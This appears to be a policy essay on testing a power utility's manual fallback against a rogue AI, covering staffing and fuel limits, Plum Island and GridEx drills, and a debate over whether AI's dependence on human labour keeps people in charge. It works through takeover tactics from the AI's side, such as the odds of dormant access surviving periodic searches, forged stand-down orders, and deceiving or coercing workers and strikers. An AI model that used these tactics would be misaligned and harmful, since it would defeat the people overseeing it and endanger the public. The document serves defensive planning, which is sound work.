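A limit on dependence has to be something an assessor can measure. Suppose an AI tool lets the example utility reduce its switching staff from 120 to 80 as people retire. At 42 hours a week, 80 people can keep pairs at 10 substations around the clock, which covers the most important sites but leaves nobody to visit the other 50. If the company wants to keep the five pairs it now has for those visits, its minimum has to be 120 people, however well the AI performs. It could also require that somebody on every shift has done each of the AI's tasks without it in the past six months.

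RAND proposes paying for training places, encouraging experienced workers to stay, writing down procedures, and keeping a reserve of workers who regularly requalify and take part in drills. It concedes that this is inefficient until there is an emergency, and that markets often don't preserve enough spare capacity on their own. A regulator may therefore have to require it, or at least let companies recover the cost.

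#### Measuring the time to reverse a deployment

The time to reverse a deployment runs from the decision to remove an AI tool until people or older software can deliver the minimum service without it. The company should measure it by removing one tool at a time under safe conditions. Mail & Guardian suggests that control rooms occasionally work with part of their AI unavailable, to find out which decisions slow down, which need extra approval and which operations have to stop. If reversing a deployment took two days last year and takes 12 now, the company has become more dependent on that tool, even if the company has passed every other test.

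An assessor who relies on contracts can misjudge a company's dependence on AI. MIRI notes that AI makes it cheaper to switch between pieces of software, so a company may find it easy to change suppliers and still be unable to go back to human staff. Dependence can also lengthen the rebuild if engineers need AI to write or test the control software. If they took twice as long without it, the rebuild in the one-company case would take 42 days instead of 21, and the fallback would have to last 44 days instead of 23.

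#### Searching for dormant access

CISA and its partners urge operators to hunt for intruders like Volt Typhoon, log network activity and store the logs centrally. The group mostly used genuine accounts and rarely needed malware, so a scan for malicious programs could miss it. Operators should also ask employees in person whether they took the actions logged under their names. Restoring even a years-old backup could bring back accounts the intruder controls, so operators should issue everyone new logins when they rebuild.

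Regular searches can make waiting a bad choice for an AI. Suppose the company searches every three months and each search has a 30 percent chance of finding the AI's dormant access. If searches are the only risk to the AI, it has about a 6 percent chance of staying hidden through the eight searches in 24 months, and waiting that long gives it less than a 2 percent chance of success. If each search has only a 10 percent chance of finding the access, waiting gives the AI a 13 percent chance of success and is a good choice.

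Eight identical searches may all miss the same hiding place, so the company should also vary its methods and sometimes bring in outside investigators. It can estimate its detection rate by having a trusted team plant harmless test accounts and counting how many the searchers find, though a capable AI would probably hide its accounts better than the test team.

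## Testing the whole plan in an exercise

The example utility could check its crews, fuel, spares and printed codes separately, pass every check, and still be unable to run its network by hand. It may have counted the same people twice. Suppose it has 120 switching staff. The switching plan uses 90 of them, the plan for protecting spare transformers uses 24 as guards, and the fuel plan sends 12 to meet tanker drivers. Each plan works alone, but together they need 126 people, and only 90 would be available with a quarter of the staff absent.

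The parts can also fail because of something none of the plans mentions. For example, a crew that can switch breakers perfectly still needs someone to tell it which ones to switch. In GridEx VI, a North American grid security exercise in November 2021, participants found that strained communications could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*.

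### Talking, drilling and switching off the screens

In a discussion exercise, managers and operators talk through an invented crisis. In a partial drill, staff carry out one part of the plan, such as operating a few substations by hand. In live operation, they run the real network without digital controls. The staff hours below are invented for the example utility.

| Exercise | What it can prove | Staff time | Danger to the public |
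|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion, 12 people for 4 hours | People agree on who decides what | 48 hours | None |
| Partial drill, pairs at 10 substations for 8 hours | Those crews can work that equipment | 160 hours | Small, and limited to a few sites |
| Live operation, 22 pairs on duty for 72 hours | The parts work together for three days | 3,168 hours | A mistake could cut off customers or injure a crew |

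Discussion exercises are inexpensive and good at exposing disagreements, but participants don't have to carry out physical steps such as finding the key to a substation. These exercises can also satisfy a regulator. American reliability standards require companies to test their plans for responding to cyber incidents, every 15 months under one standard and every 36 months under another. Graham (2025), the security chief of the power cooperative Basin Electric, explains in *GridEx VIII* that a ready-made slide deck with notes for the facilitator can help meet these requirements. The standards he describes cover incident response, so a company that complies with them may never have tried running its network by hand.

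A partial drill can leave out the problem the company is worried about. The grid operator PJM held restoration drills in autumn 2025 in which companies reported every hour how much generation and demand they had restored. Newer operators learned to balance the two, and some companies discovered that their restoration plans needed more detail (PJM, 2026). Participants also listed good real-time data among the things that went well, but an AI attack might take that data away. Other drills deliberately isolate a single weakness, such as the one in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Connected Under Pressure*, which tests whether an organisation can reach a partner over its backup communications.

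Live operation is the most convincing test and also the most dangerous. A company can reduce the danger by keeping the digital system running and covering only the participating operators' screens, while a separate safety team watches the system and can stop the exercise. It should begin with one substation in mild weather and attempt the whole minimum service only after several smaller tests. The safety team also has to record every time it intervenes, because a plan has not passed if the team had to intervene three times in 72 hours.

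Even a 72-hour exercise would end before the example utility ran out of diesel. The company can't practise for 23 days, but it can start an exercise as if it were already day 15. The tanks would be at the level the plan predicts for that day, a quarter of the staff would be absent, and retired employees would work alongside the regular crews. This would test how the company copes with the handovers and shortages of a long emergency without exhausting anyone first.

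### Restarting a grid on Plum Island

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held seven exercises between 2017 and October 2020 on Plum Island, off the coast of Long Island, where it could use live power without risking anybody's supply. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes a small working grid with miniature substations and control systems of the kinds North American utilities commonly use. E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* adds that the grid's wires carried 13,200 volts and had no connection to the wider grid.

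Crews had to carry out a black start, restarting a dead grid without outside power. They brought up one utility, used it to start the next, and continued until electricity reached a "critical asset" on the island. Meanwhile a red team, playing the attacker, kept trying to stop them. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, told E&E News, "We try to make this as painful as possible". Twelve private organisations sent power engineers and cybersecurity staff, who worked alongside the researchers whose tools DARPA was testing.

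The November 2018 exercise lasted seven days. Defense One (2018) reported that in the scenario, a cyberattack had blacked out the country for weeks and left one utility running, and that crews had to route that utility's power to the asset one substation at a time. CyberScoop reported that they also had to synchronise two mock utilities, which means matching the timing of their alternating currents before connecting them. Then an attack tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations and the crews had to start again from nothing, Newman (2018) reported for Wired.

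T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) is a participant's account by Craig Miller, who was chief scientist of the association of American rural electricity cooperatives. The scenario assumed no phones or internet. A component that crews had cleaned could be infected again once they connected it to one they hadn't, so they checked the system after each step. If a breaker moved without a genuine order, the operator could send a technician to switch it to local control and work it by hand. Most breakers in local mode ignore remote commands.

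Miller writes that his association's monitoring tool gave an accurate picture of the grid in every exercise up to then. He helped to develop the tool, so his claim needs independent support. Tim Yardley, who led the work on the test grid, was more critical of the tools in general. He said in the Information Trust Institute's *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* that some of them relied on assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in a real restoration. Finding such assumptions is a good reason to test on a working grid.

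In the final exercise, which lasted five days, volunteers from utilities and the National Guard, rather than the researchers, operated the tools. Because of COVID-19, many participants joined over a remote link, which a company under attack by an AI might have to do without.

The exercises are good evidence that crews can restore a small grid while it is still under attack, but much weaker evidence about holding time. The programme aimed to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. That is less than a third of the 23 days in the one-company case. The crews also had researchers beside them and no customers to serve, and DARPA's account gives no restoration times or error counts.

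A real network would also be harder to restore. DARPA says a company that loses its control software may spend weeks modeling tens of thousands of points in its network by hand from incomplete data. A prototype from Carnegie Mellon University can build the model in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. Against a rogue AI, the laptop helps only if the AI has never had access to it.

The Department of Energy took over the idea and now holds an annual exercise, Liberty Eclipse, on Plum Island. Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid* describes four kinds of attacker in one recent edition: a noisy beginner, a data thief, a vandal, and a skilled intruder who stays hidden and engineers a particular effect. The last most resembles a patient AI, although people from utilities, national laboratories and partner countries designed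 the attacks.

The National Guard's Cyber Shield exercise lasted longer, from 12 to 25 July 2026. More than 1,000 troops and civilian experts defended a simulated power grid with some physical equipment attached, according to SC Media's *National Guard’s Cyber Shield exercise focuses on power sector defense* (2026). They practised finding and fixing weaknesses in control networks. Those skills would mainly shorten a rebuild, and a company would still need crews to keep the service going during it.

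### GridEx VIII

GridEx, which the North American electricity industry holds every two years, is far larger than the Plum Island exercises, but its attacks and damage are simulated. The American Public Power Association reported that more than 370 organisations, 48 percent more than in 2023, took part in GridEx VIII on 18 and 19 November 2025, and that a discussion exercise followed on 20 November.

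The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. It included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). Participants stayed at their own workplaces. A control team in the Washington area sent them a sequence of scripted events, called injects, and they responded by practising their procedures and exchanging simulated messages, according to SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025* (2025). The aims included testing plans for sharing staff and equipment, working with gas, telecoms and water companies, and finding weaknesses in backup communications.

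NERC published its lessons in March 2026. In one scenario, drones attacked a nuclear power station's switchyard and a transformer station. According to NERC's report, as quoted by Utility Dive, participants noted a "variety of guidance" from government agencies about which laws apply and which detection equipment they may use. A NERC vice-president said utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to identify technology that companies can lawfully use and to clarify what help they can expect. People talking through a scenario can find a legal gap like this just as well as crews in the field can.

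The format was less suitable for testing endurance. In PJM's region, play ran from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on both days, according to PJM's schedule (2025), so no night shift had to take over and no crew reached a third day. PJM also fixed the injects by the end of September and held a meeting on 16 October to walk companies through the scenario. This preparation helps hundreds of organisations play together, but it leaves less room for surprise. Individual companies may have added their own manual drills, though the shared format did not depend on them.

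Smaller utilities could use a boxed version with ready-made injects and select the most relevant ones. Graham says this would let a small planning team run a realistic exercise, and it probably does. But it also lets a company leave out the event it would handle worst, so someone other than the plan's owner should choose the injects.

### Exercises that deceive their players

A patient AI would lie to operators, so an exercise in which they receive only accurate information can't show how they would cope. Weiss said that a cyberattack can make a substation appear to have power when it has none, so that nobody tries to restore it. DARPA does not say in its account whether the red team did this to the crews on Plum Island.

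Tests of security teams show why surprise matters. In August 2026 CISA published results from two infrastructure organisations that had asked its red team to attack them. At one, the security team never flagged the intruders as they took over workstations and moved through the network. At the other, staff caught and isolated the first attempt, and later intercepted part of a second test that started inside the network (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). Two volunteers are too few to show how common either result is. But both organisations presumably had written procedures, and reading them would not have revealed which security team would notice the intruders.

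For the example utility, the exercise team could show false readings on a training copy of the control-room screens and telephone crews with false orders. Staff should know that the exercise may include deception, but not when. An observer at each substation, who knows the true state of the equipment, would stop any dangerous switching. Everyone also needs a code word, shared only on paper, to confirm that a message is real. Without one, an AI that learned the date could attack during the exercise, and staff might mistake real alarms for part of it.

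A company could also have an AI play the attacker, ideally on an isolated test grid like the one on Plum Island. The isolation would have to be physical, because the agent that pressured a software maintainer in AISI's exercise had internet access, and one told to attack a utility could do more damage. A defence that stopped the current model might still fail against later ones.

### A rehearsed fallback and one on paper

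When a company says "we would switch to manual", its staff may have done so recently, or the switch may exist only in a written plan. An assessor can find out which by asking for five things that someone else could observe.

| Criterion | On paper | Rehearsed |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to disconnect | "Senior management will decide" | A named supervisor on each shift, who has done it in an exercise without asking anyone |
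| Trigger | "In the event of serious compromise" | Two panel readings that contradict the screens within an hour |
| Minimum service | "Essential customers" | A printed list of substations and the load each must carry |
| Duration | "For as long as necessary" | A stated number of days, with evidence for each limit |
| Recorded results | "Exercise completed successfully" | Times, mistakes, rescues and the names of those who took part |

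Authority is the easiest of these to get wrong. A supervisor who has the right to disconnect the network may still phone a director at three in the morning before acting, because a false alarm could end the supervisor's career. The company should promise in writing not to punish anyone who disconnects it in good faith, and at least one exercise should start at night with the director unreachable.

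A trigger for switching to manual control has to be something staff can see. No list of triggers will cover every case, so operators should also be able to switch when the screens and the equipment disagree in a way they can't explain. If the company uses an AI tool, operators should stop following its advice under the same conditions.

The record should include how long crews took to bring the network under safe manual control. A company might expect this to take 30 minutes and find that it takes five hours because nobody remembers the normal settings. The record should also include what share of each shift has taken part. If the six most experienced people do every exercise, the company learns little about how the other 114 would perform.

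### One assessment of the example utility

The holding time is the shortest of the company's limits. If the diesel lasts *F* days, the staff last *W* days and the spare parts last *P* days, then

holding time = min(*F*, *W*, *P*)

Suppose the example utility promises to supply only the customers on its priority list, and that this requires 22 pairs of switching staff on duty around the clock. With 90 people available, each has to work about 84 hours a week. The utility assumes they can do this safely for 21 days. It also assumes that a supplier could deliver enough diesel for 60 days, and that no attack uses up its spare transformers, so *P* is not the shortest limit.

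| | No fuel deliveries | Fuel deliveries | Fuel deliveries and relief staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel lasts | 4 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Staff last | 21 days | 21 days | 31 days |
| Holding time | 4 days | 21 days | 31 days |
| Longer than 23 days? | No | No | Yes |

A manager who saw only the 4-day result might spend the whole budget on fuel. Tanks six times as large would hold 24 days of diesel, enough on their own for the 23-day case, but the plan would still fail on day 21 because of the staff. Adding relief staff but no fuel would also fail, because the generators would stop after four days.

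The 31 days come from a crude rule about fatigue. The company assumes that each person can safely work at most 126 extra hours, the total from working 84 hours a week instead of 42 for three weeks. If 12 absent employees return and 20 retired ones work 21 hours a week each, the regular staff need to work only 70 hours a week. That is 28 extra hours a week, so they reach the limit after 31 days. People do not tire at such a steady rate, and a 70-hour week is still dangerous, so an exercise should measure mistakes near the end of long shifts.

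Under the same rule, the plan lasts more than 23 days only if the extra people start work by about day 16. An exercise can test that by calling all 32 without warning and counting who turns up. The plan can't cover the three-month case with these numbers, because lasting 90 days would take about 146 full-time people, 56 more than the company has available.

Suppose that on day 5 a forged message convinces a dispatcher that the attack is over, and the dispatcher cancels the diesel deliveries and sends the relief staff home. The company refills a quarter of its 60 sites each day, so 15 would run out of fuel within a day and the rest within four. If one of the 15 is on the priority list, the holding time falls from 31 days to about 6. Fuel and staffing would both have passed if the company had tested them separately. To guard against this kind of deception, two people should have to confirm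 any order to stand down, each using different evidence.

A shared dependency can have the same effect without anyone being deceived. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), from the American water industry's centre for sharing threat information, warns that operational technology often relies on office systems for logins, time signals and backups. Isolation would cut off these services as well as the attacker. The example utility might use one radio network for switching orders, fuel rounds and calling in relief staff. If its only mast failed on day 3, crews would get no orders, drivers would get no changes to their rounds and relief staff would not be called in. Each separate test would have passed because the radio was working at the time.

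The company should therefore switch off something that several parts share during the exercise, and see which of the tests below it still passes.

| Test | Passing result | Sign of false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnection | The supervisor on duty disconnects the network within the target time | The exercise starts with the network already disconnected |
| Readings | Crews find the planted false readings | The screens were accurate throughout |
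| Orders | Staff refuse false orders and still carry out genuine ones | Staff knew when the false calls would come |
| Staffing | Two nights and every handover, with a quarter of staff absent | Play stopped at 4 p.m. |
| Fuel | A tanker fills real tanks from the paper list | The supplier said it could deliver |
| Spares | A crew moves a spare to a site it fits | Somebody checked the inventory |
| Relief staff | Enough people turn up and start work | The plan lists their telephone numbers |
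| Whole plan | Minimum service for 72 hours without a rescue | Each part passed on a different day, using the same people |

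## Deciding whether working manual control keeps humans in charge

Suppose the example utility passes every test and can supply its priority customers by hand for 31 days. That is good evidence for the survival claim if the AI is running in one company's data centres. It doesn't settle the control claim, which is that an AI could not take lasting control while people run the physical world. An AI might try to influence whoever decides when to open the breakers, without tampering with the breakers themselves.

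### Why an AI might need people

The argument that working manual control keeps humans in charge rests on an AI's dependence on human work. Its chips need a lot of electricity and cooling. When parts break, people mine the materials for new ones, then make, deliver and install them. An AI that wrecks the society doing this work also disables itself, but if it leaves society intact, the workers can withhold what it needs.

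Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, holds a version of this view. A reader commenting on Understanding AI quotes him as writing that few if any robots have the agility to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Lee also argues in his essay that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He proposes keeping AI out of weapons and key infrastructure.

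Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that such an attack would probably doom the AI too, because it needs people to run the power plants and replace its chips. Advanced chips last only about five to seven years, and making new ones takes specialists in several parts of the world who learned much of what they know on the job and never wrote it down.

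AI Impacts also answers some objections. An AI might be able to work all of this out for itself, but if it killed everyone without practising, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. If it practised first, people would notice it making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could try to persuade or enslave the specialists, but they are numerous and scattered. An AI that didn't care about its own survival might attack anyway, though it would have less reason to seek power.

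One reader objected that an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many. The reader thought AI Impacts had overlooked partial solutions because it never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. This criticism is fair, since an AI could stockpile chips, run fewer copies of itself, or let most of a country lose power while protecting the power lines to its data centres.

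How long chips last also limits what people can achieve by withholding new ones. If the chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, an AI that gets no replacements loses about 1.4 percent of its chips in 31 days and about 4 percent in 90. The example utility would run out of rested staff long before the AI ran short of chips. Electricity is the only item on the list that people could withhold quickly enough to matter during a manual fallback.

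RAND's work on extinction supports part of the argument. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. They found that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Engineered diseases or very potent greenhouse gases could in principle kill everyone, but either would be immensely difficult to carry out. An AI would need four things to succeed:

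- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

An AI that physically depended on people would lack the last of these. But Vermeer's team deliberately excluded all outcomes short of extinction, including the collapse of society. An AI that can't survive without people has a strong reason to keep them alive, but it could do that while ruling them.

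### Self-sufficient AI

In an early 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed that AIs would no longer need people once they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. To stay switched on, they would have to repair the power plants and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more power plants. She says today's AIs can't do this.

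The definition depends on what AIs are doing as well as what they could do. If people were still maintaining the power plants and then all died, even a very capable AI might struggle to build enough robots before the grid failed. Manual skills therefore have some value even if there is never a blackout, because every physical job that people keep makes AI less self-sufficient. Cotra doubts that this would delay AI self-sufficiency for long. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, with regulation or habit delaying them by no more than a couple of years. Keeping crews at a utility also wouldn't stop a data centre operator from building and automating its own power station.

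### What Cotra and Lee disagree about

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee explain why their estimates differ so much.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
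| Robot hands | Poor "brains" are probably a bigger problem than poor bodies | No robot comes close to a human hand's touch and precision |
| Repair | AI might find a different technology, perhaps based on biology | Robots that keep breaking down are not worth building in large numbers |
| Scale | Production could keep growing quickly once robots are useful | 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to 100 million or more robots |
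| Tacit knowledge | AI can train on it, or learn by trial and error | Much of it exists only in the heads of specialists |

The disagreement about robot hands matters because it affects how much warning people would get. Lee says dancing is easier for robots than picking something up without crushing it. If he is right, engineers would have to invent and manufacture better hands, which people would notice. If Cotra is right, new software could make existing robots much more useful almost overnight. RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it adds that existing good practice for such machines could reduce the risk if companies apply it properly.

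There are not yet millions of capable humanoid robots. Cotra believes manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands, and she agrees they are not very useful. Neither she nor Lee cites measurements of how well robot hands work or how often the robots break down, so both forecasts rest heavily on judgement.

Lee's main evidence is how slowly simpler robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. A humanoid robot is far more complicated, and it won't be economical if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. The delivery robots are good evidence that working technology can spread slowly when profits are thin, but weaker evidence about chip factories, where Cotra expects demand for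 AI chips to create strong pressure to automate.

To see how much repair matters, suppose manufacturers make 10,000 useful robots in the first year and double their output every year after that. Nobody has shown that such a trend has begun. The table gives the year in which the number of working robots would reach each level.

| Working robots | If they never wear out | If each lasts a year | If each lasts a week |
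|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 14 |
| 10 million | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 17 |
| 100 million | Year 14 | Year 15 | Year 20 |

The AI would be set back by six or seven years if its robots lasted only a week, but hardly at all if they lasted a year. The number of robots it needs makes a similar difference. Cotra's 10-year timeline looks possible with 10 million reliable robots, but only if the doubling starts now and never slows.

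Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers have tacit knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do a new task badly at first and then improve. Her reply is stronger for the chip factories than for the thousands of less profitable trades that supply them, though she expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps.

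She also thinks an AI might bypass humanoid robots by directing laboratory research into tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks a very intelligent AI would probably find some such route, but that it might take decades. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* gives a reason for doubt: living things are too complex for anybody to predict by thought alone, so even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

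Lee and Cotra would both watch robot hands, output, cost and repairs over the next few years. Lee pays particular attention to humanoid robots. If companies mostly buy specialised machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, he expects people to remain essential. Cotra would also like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and count the people it can't do without. She guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

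The two of them differ very little on a plan that covers the next year or two, since both think AI still depends on people. If a plan is supposed to protect the public into the late 2030s, it is not safe to assume that AI will still physically depend on people.

### Taking control while still needing people

Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. She adds that they might become self-sufficient afterwards, partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lack.

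Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which an AI makes all the major decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do what it tells them. Lee thought this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, but he hoped people would not put up with it. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee thought they would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is spread out. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1 percent of the job that the robots can't.

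Even if an AI needed Lee's 40 million workers, they would be only about one in 200 people alive. The AI wouldn't need anyone else's labour, so other people could resist only indirectly, such as by sheltering and feeding workers who refused.

These workers would not all have to support the AI. It could pay some, threaten others and deceive the rest, as Russia's recruiters in Europe already do. Some could help it unknowingly just by doing their usual jobs. A commenter on Lee's essay gives the example of a warehouse where software tells people what to take off the shelves and where to send it. If a rogue AI took over the software, the workers could ship whatever it ordered without noticing anything unusual.

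In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues more broadly that AIs could defeat all of humanity if they had that goal. To answer the objection that AIs have no bodies, he compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would have good reason to worry about them even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

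Lee apparently answered Karnofsky in the comments under his own essay. He could not accept the step in which the AIs "develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilization". Even an AI with a trillion dollars and the ability to do the work of a million people, he argued, would need a permit to build a large factory in most developed countries, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. A remote island has no port or airport, and a sudden stream of deliveries there would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce small arms but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

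This is a strong argument against a secret robot army, and it fits the earlier estimate that large plots tend to leak. It is much weaker against an AI that works through a government or an army, which already has the permits and factories. In the same discussion, Lee accepted that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. But he considered the claim that AI could influence politics unpredictably very different from the claim that it could cause human extinction. They are different, but an AI that gained lasting political power would disprove the claim that humans stay in charge, even if it killed no one.

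Lee's newsletter gives two more reasons to doubt that intelligence brings political power. Brilliant scientists such as Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but the politicians stayed in charge because they controlled the resources. And if one AI turns hostile, people can ask other AIs for advice, so the hostile AI has to outwit humans advised by the second-best AI.

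Neither reason is conclusive. Officials may come to rely on one AI for their briefings, plans and budgets, whereas Roosevelt and Churchill had sources of information other than Fermi and Turing. Advice from another AI helps if that AI is independent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face quickly joined in with their peers. A cautious government would therefore use AIs from different developers and keep some human experts who don't consult any of them.

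An AI could also gain influence slowly as people hand over decisions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux discusses a model of how AI could erode human agency over time. Boudreaux, who also worked on the Robot Insurgency exercise, built the model with the mathematician Alvin Moon. He wanted to know how people would notice that they were losing agency.

The example utility could pass a test of its manual controls without anyone noticing that no human had made a real decision. An AI may have written the plan, chosen which customers come first and drafted the briefing that the manager read before signing. Two people who know each other could then stand at a breaker, check the printed code, read the meters and turn the handle, exactly as the plan requires.

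An organization could test whether its managers' approval is a real check on the AI by giving them 20 plans, five of which contain a planted error, such as a hospital in the wrong place on the priority list. If the managers approve four of the five flawed plans, their signature is a formality. They should have information that doesn't come from the AI, enough time to read each plan, and the authority to reject it without having to write a better one.

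### Refusal, leaks and strikes

A strike's power against an AI depends on how many workers the AI can spare. Suppose the AI controls the example utility's management and needs 110 of the 120 switching staff to keep its data centres supplied. If 11 refuse to work, it has too few. If automation cuts the number it needs to 30, it will still have enough after 90 walk out. Automation can therefore weaken the workers' position long before it replaces all of them.

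This is why Cotra thinks it matters exactly how many people an AI needs. While it needs millions, it has to satisfy people in many countries with different loyalties, most of whom it can't watch closely. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, it might manage with a small group of people who were coerced or willingly changed sides.

The risk of leaks already limits a one-night attack, and it grows over a longer campaign. Suppose each person who knows about the AI's plan has a 0.1 percent chance each month of revealing it, independently of the others.

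| People who know | Chance that nobody reveals it in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | About 6 in a million |

The AI can avoid much of this risk by telling people as little as possible. The warehouse workers in the earlier example would have nothing to reveal. Leaks also do more to stop an AI from taking power than to remove it afterwards, because an AI that governs openly has less to hide.

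A strike against an AI would be hard to organise. The AI could offer some workers more money, impersonate their union representatives and tell each crew that the others had gone back to work. The workers would also be reluctant to harm their neighbours, and the AI could present itself as the side that wanted to keep the lights on.

A working manual fallback would help the strikers. If crews can supply hospitals and waterworks by hand, they can refuse to run the rest of the network for the AI without cutting off the people who most need power. How long they can do this depends on the holding time, so the fuel and relief staff that help a company survive an attack would also strengthen its workers' bargaining position. But the workers would need to know that an AI was giving the orders, and many might prefer its management to a strike.

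### Cutting power to data centres

Electricity is the most obvious thing to withhold. A large data centre often has its own substation, so a crew may be able to disconnect it without affecting other customers. If the crew opens the breaker by hand and leaves it in local mode, the AI can't close it again through software. Manual control therefore lets people physically stop computers, at least the ones in the company's region.

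Power companies already cut or reduce supply to large computing sites for ordinary reasons. Hydro-Québec's terms for cryptocurrency miners allow it to reduce their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak, at two hours' notice and for up to 300 hours a year. Google has agreed with American utilities to reduce its data centres' demand by up to 1 gigawatt when the grid is short of power. These arrangements show that reducing a site's power is practical when the customer cooperates, but they are too slow and too short to safeguard against a rogue AI. An AI could use two hours' notice to copy itself elsewhere, and 300 hours is 12.5 days, less than half the length of the 30-day search for an AI running on several cloud providers.

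Colgan and colleagues found legal obstacles, but the bigger difficulty is that many data centres can run without the grid. Suppose a data centre and a hospital depend on the same high-voltage line, and the hospital, like the example utility, has four days of diesel. If the crew can't cut off one without the other, the outcome depends on the data centre's on-site power supply.

| Data centre's own supply | When it stops | When the hospital runs out of diesel |
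|---|---|---|
| Batteries only | Within minutes | After 4 days |
| Diesel for 2 days, no deliveries | After 2 days | After 4 days |
| Diesel for 2 days, with deliveries | When deliveries stop | After 4 days, unless it also gets deliveries |
| Its own gas power plant | When somebody stops the gas | After 4 days, unless it gets deliveries |

If the data centre had only batteries or a small diesel tank, cutting the line could shut it down before the hospital was in serious danger, provided that the hospital's generators started. A data centre with its own gas plant would stay powered for longer than the hospital. The people trying to stop the AI would have to shut off the gas or get into the building and stop the generators, and then they might not need to cut the line.

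Switching off the data centre could harm the hospital even if they are on separate power lines, because the hospital's patient records, telephone service or pharmacy orders may run on computers there. The utility may not know this, and the data centre's operator may not know exactly what its customers run. Using the manual fallback could then cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

The disconnection can also destabilise the grid. If a data centre suddenly stops drawing 100 megawatts, power stations have to reduce their output by the same amount or the frequency will rise. Crews balancing a network by hand should lower the load in steps if the site's operator is cooperating, and have a generator ready to reduce output if not.

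A company that wants this option should prepare a paper sheet for every large data centre it serves. The sheet should say which breaker disconnects the site, what generators and fuel the site has, how staff can stop the generators by hand, and which vital services run inside. The company and the data centre's operator should agree on the sheet in advance and check it on site, because a new gas turbine could make last year's version useless.

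Grid operators also need to decide who can order a data centre's power cut, because an AI could forge that order. It could target a data centre that hosts hospital records or runs the tools defenders are using to find the AI. Two people with different evidence should confirm the order, as they would for any critical switching. Operators should also ask where else the AI may be running. If other copies are abroad, a regional power cut may slow the AI down, but crews should not end manual operation just because the local data centre has lost power.
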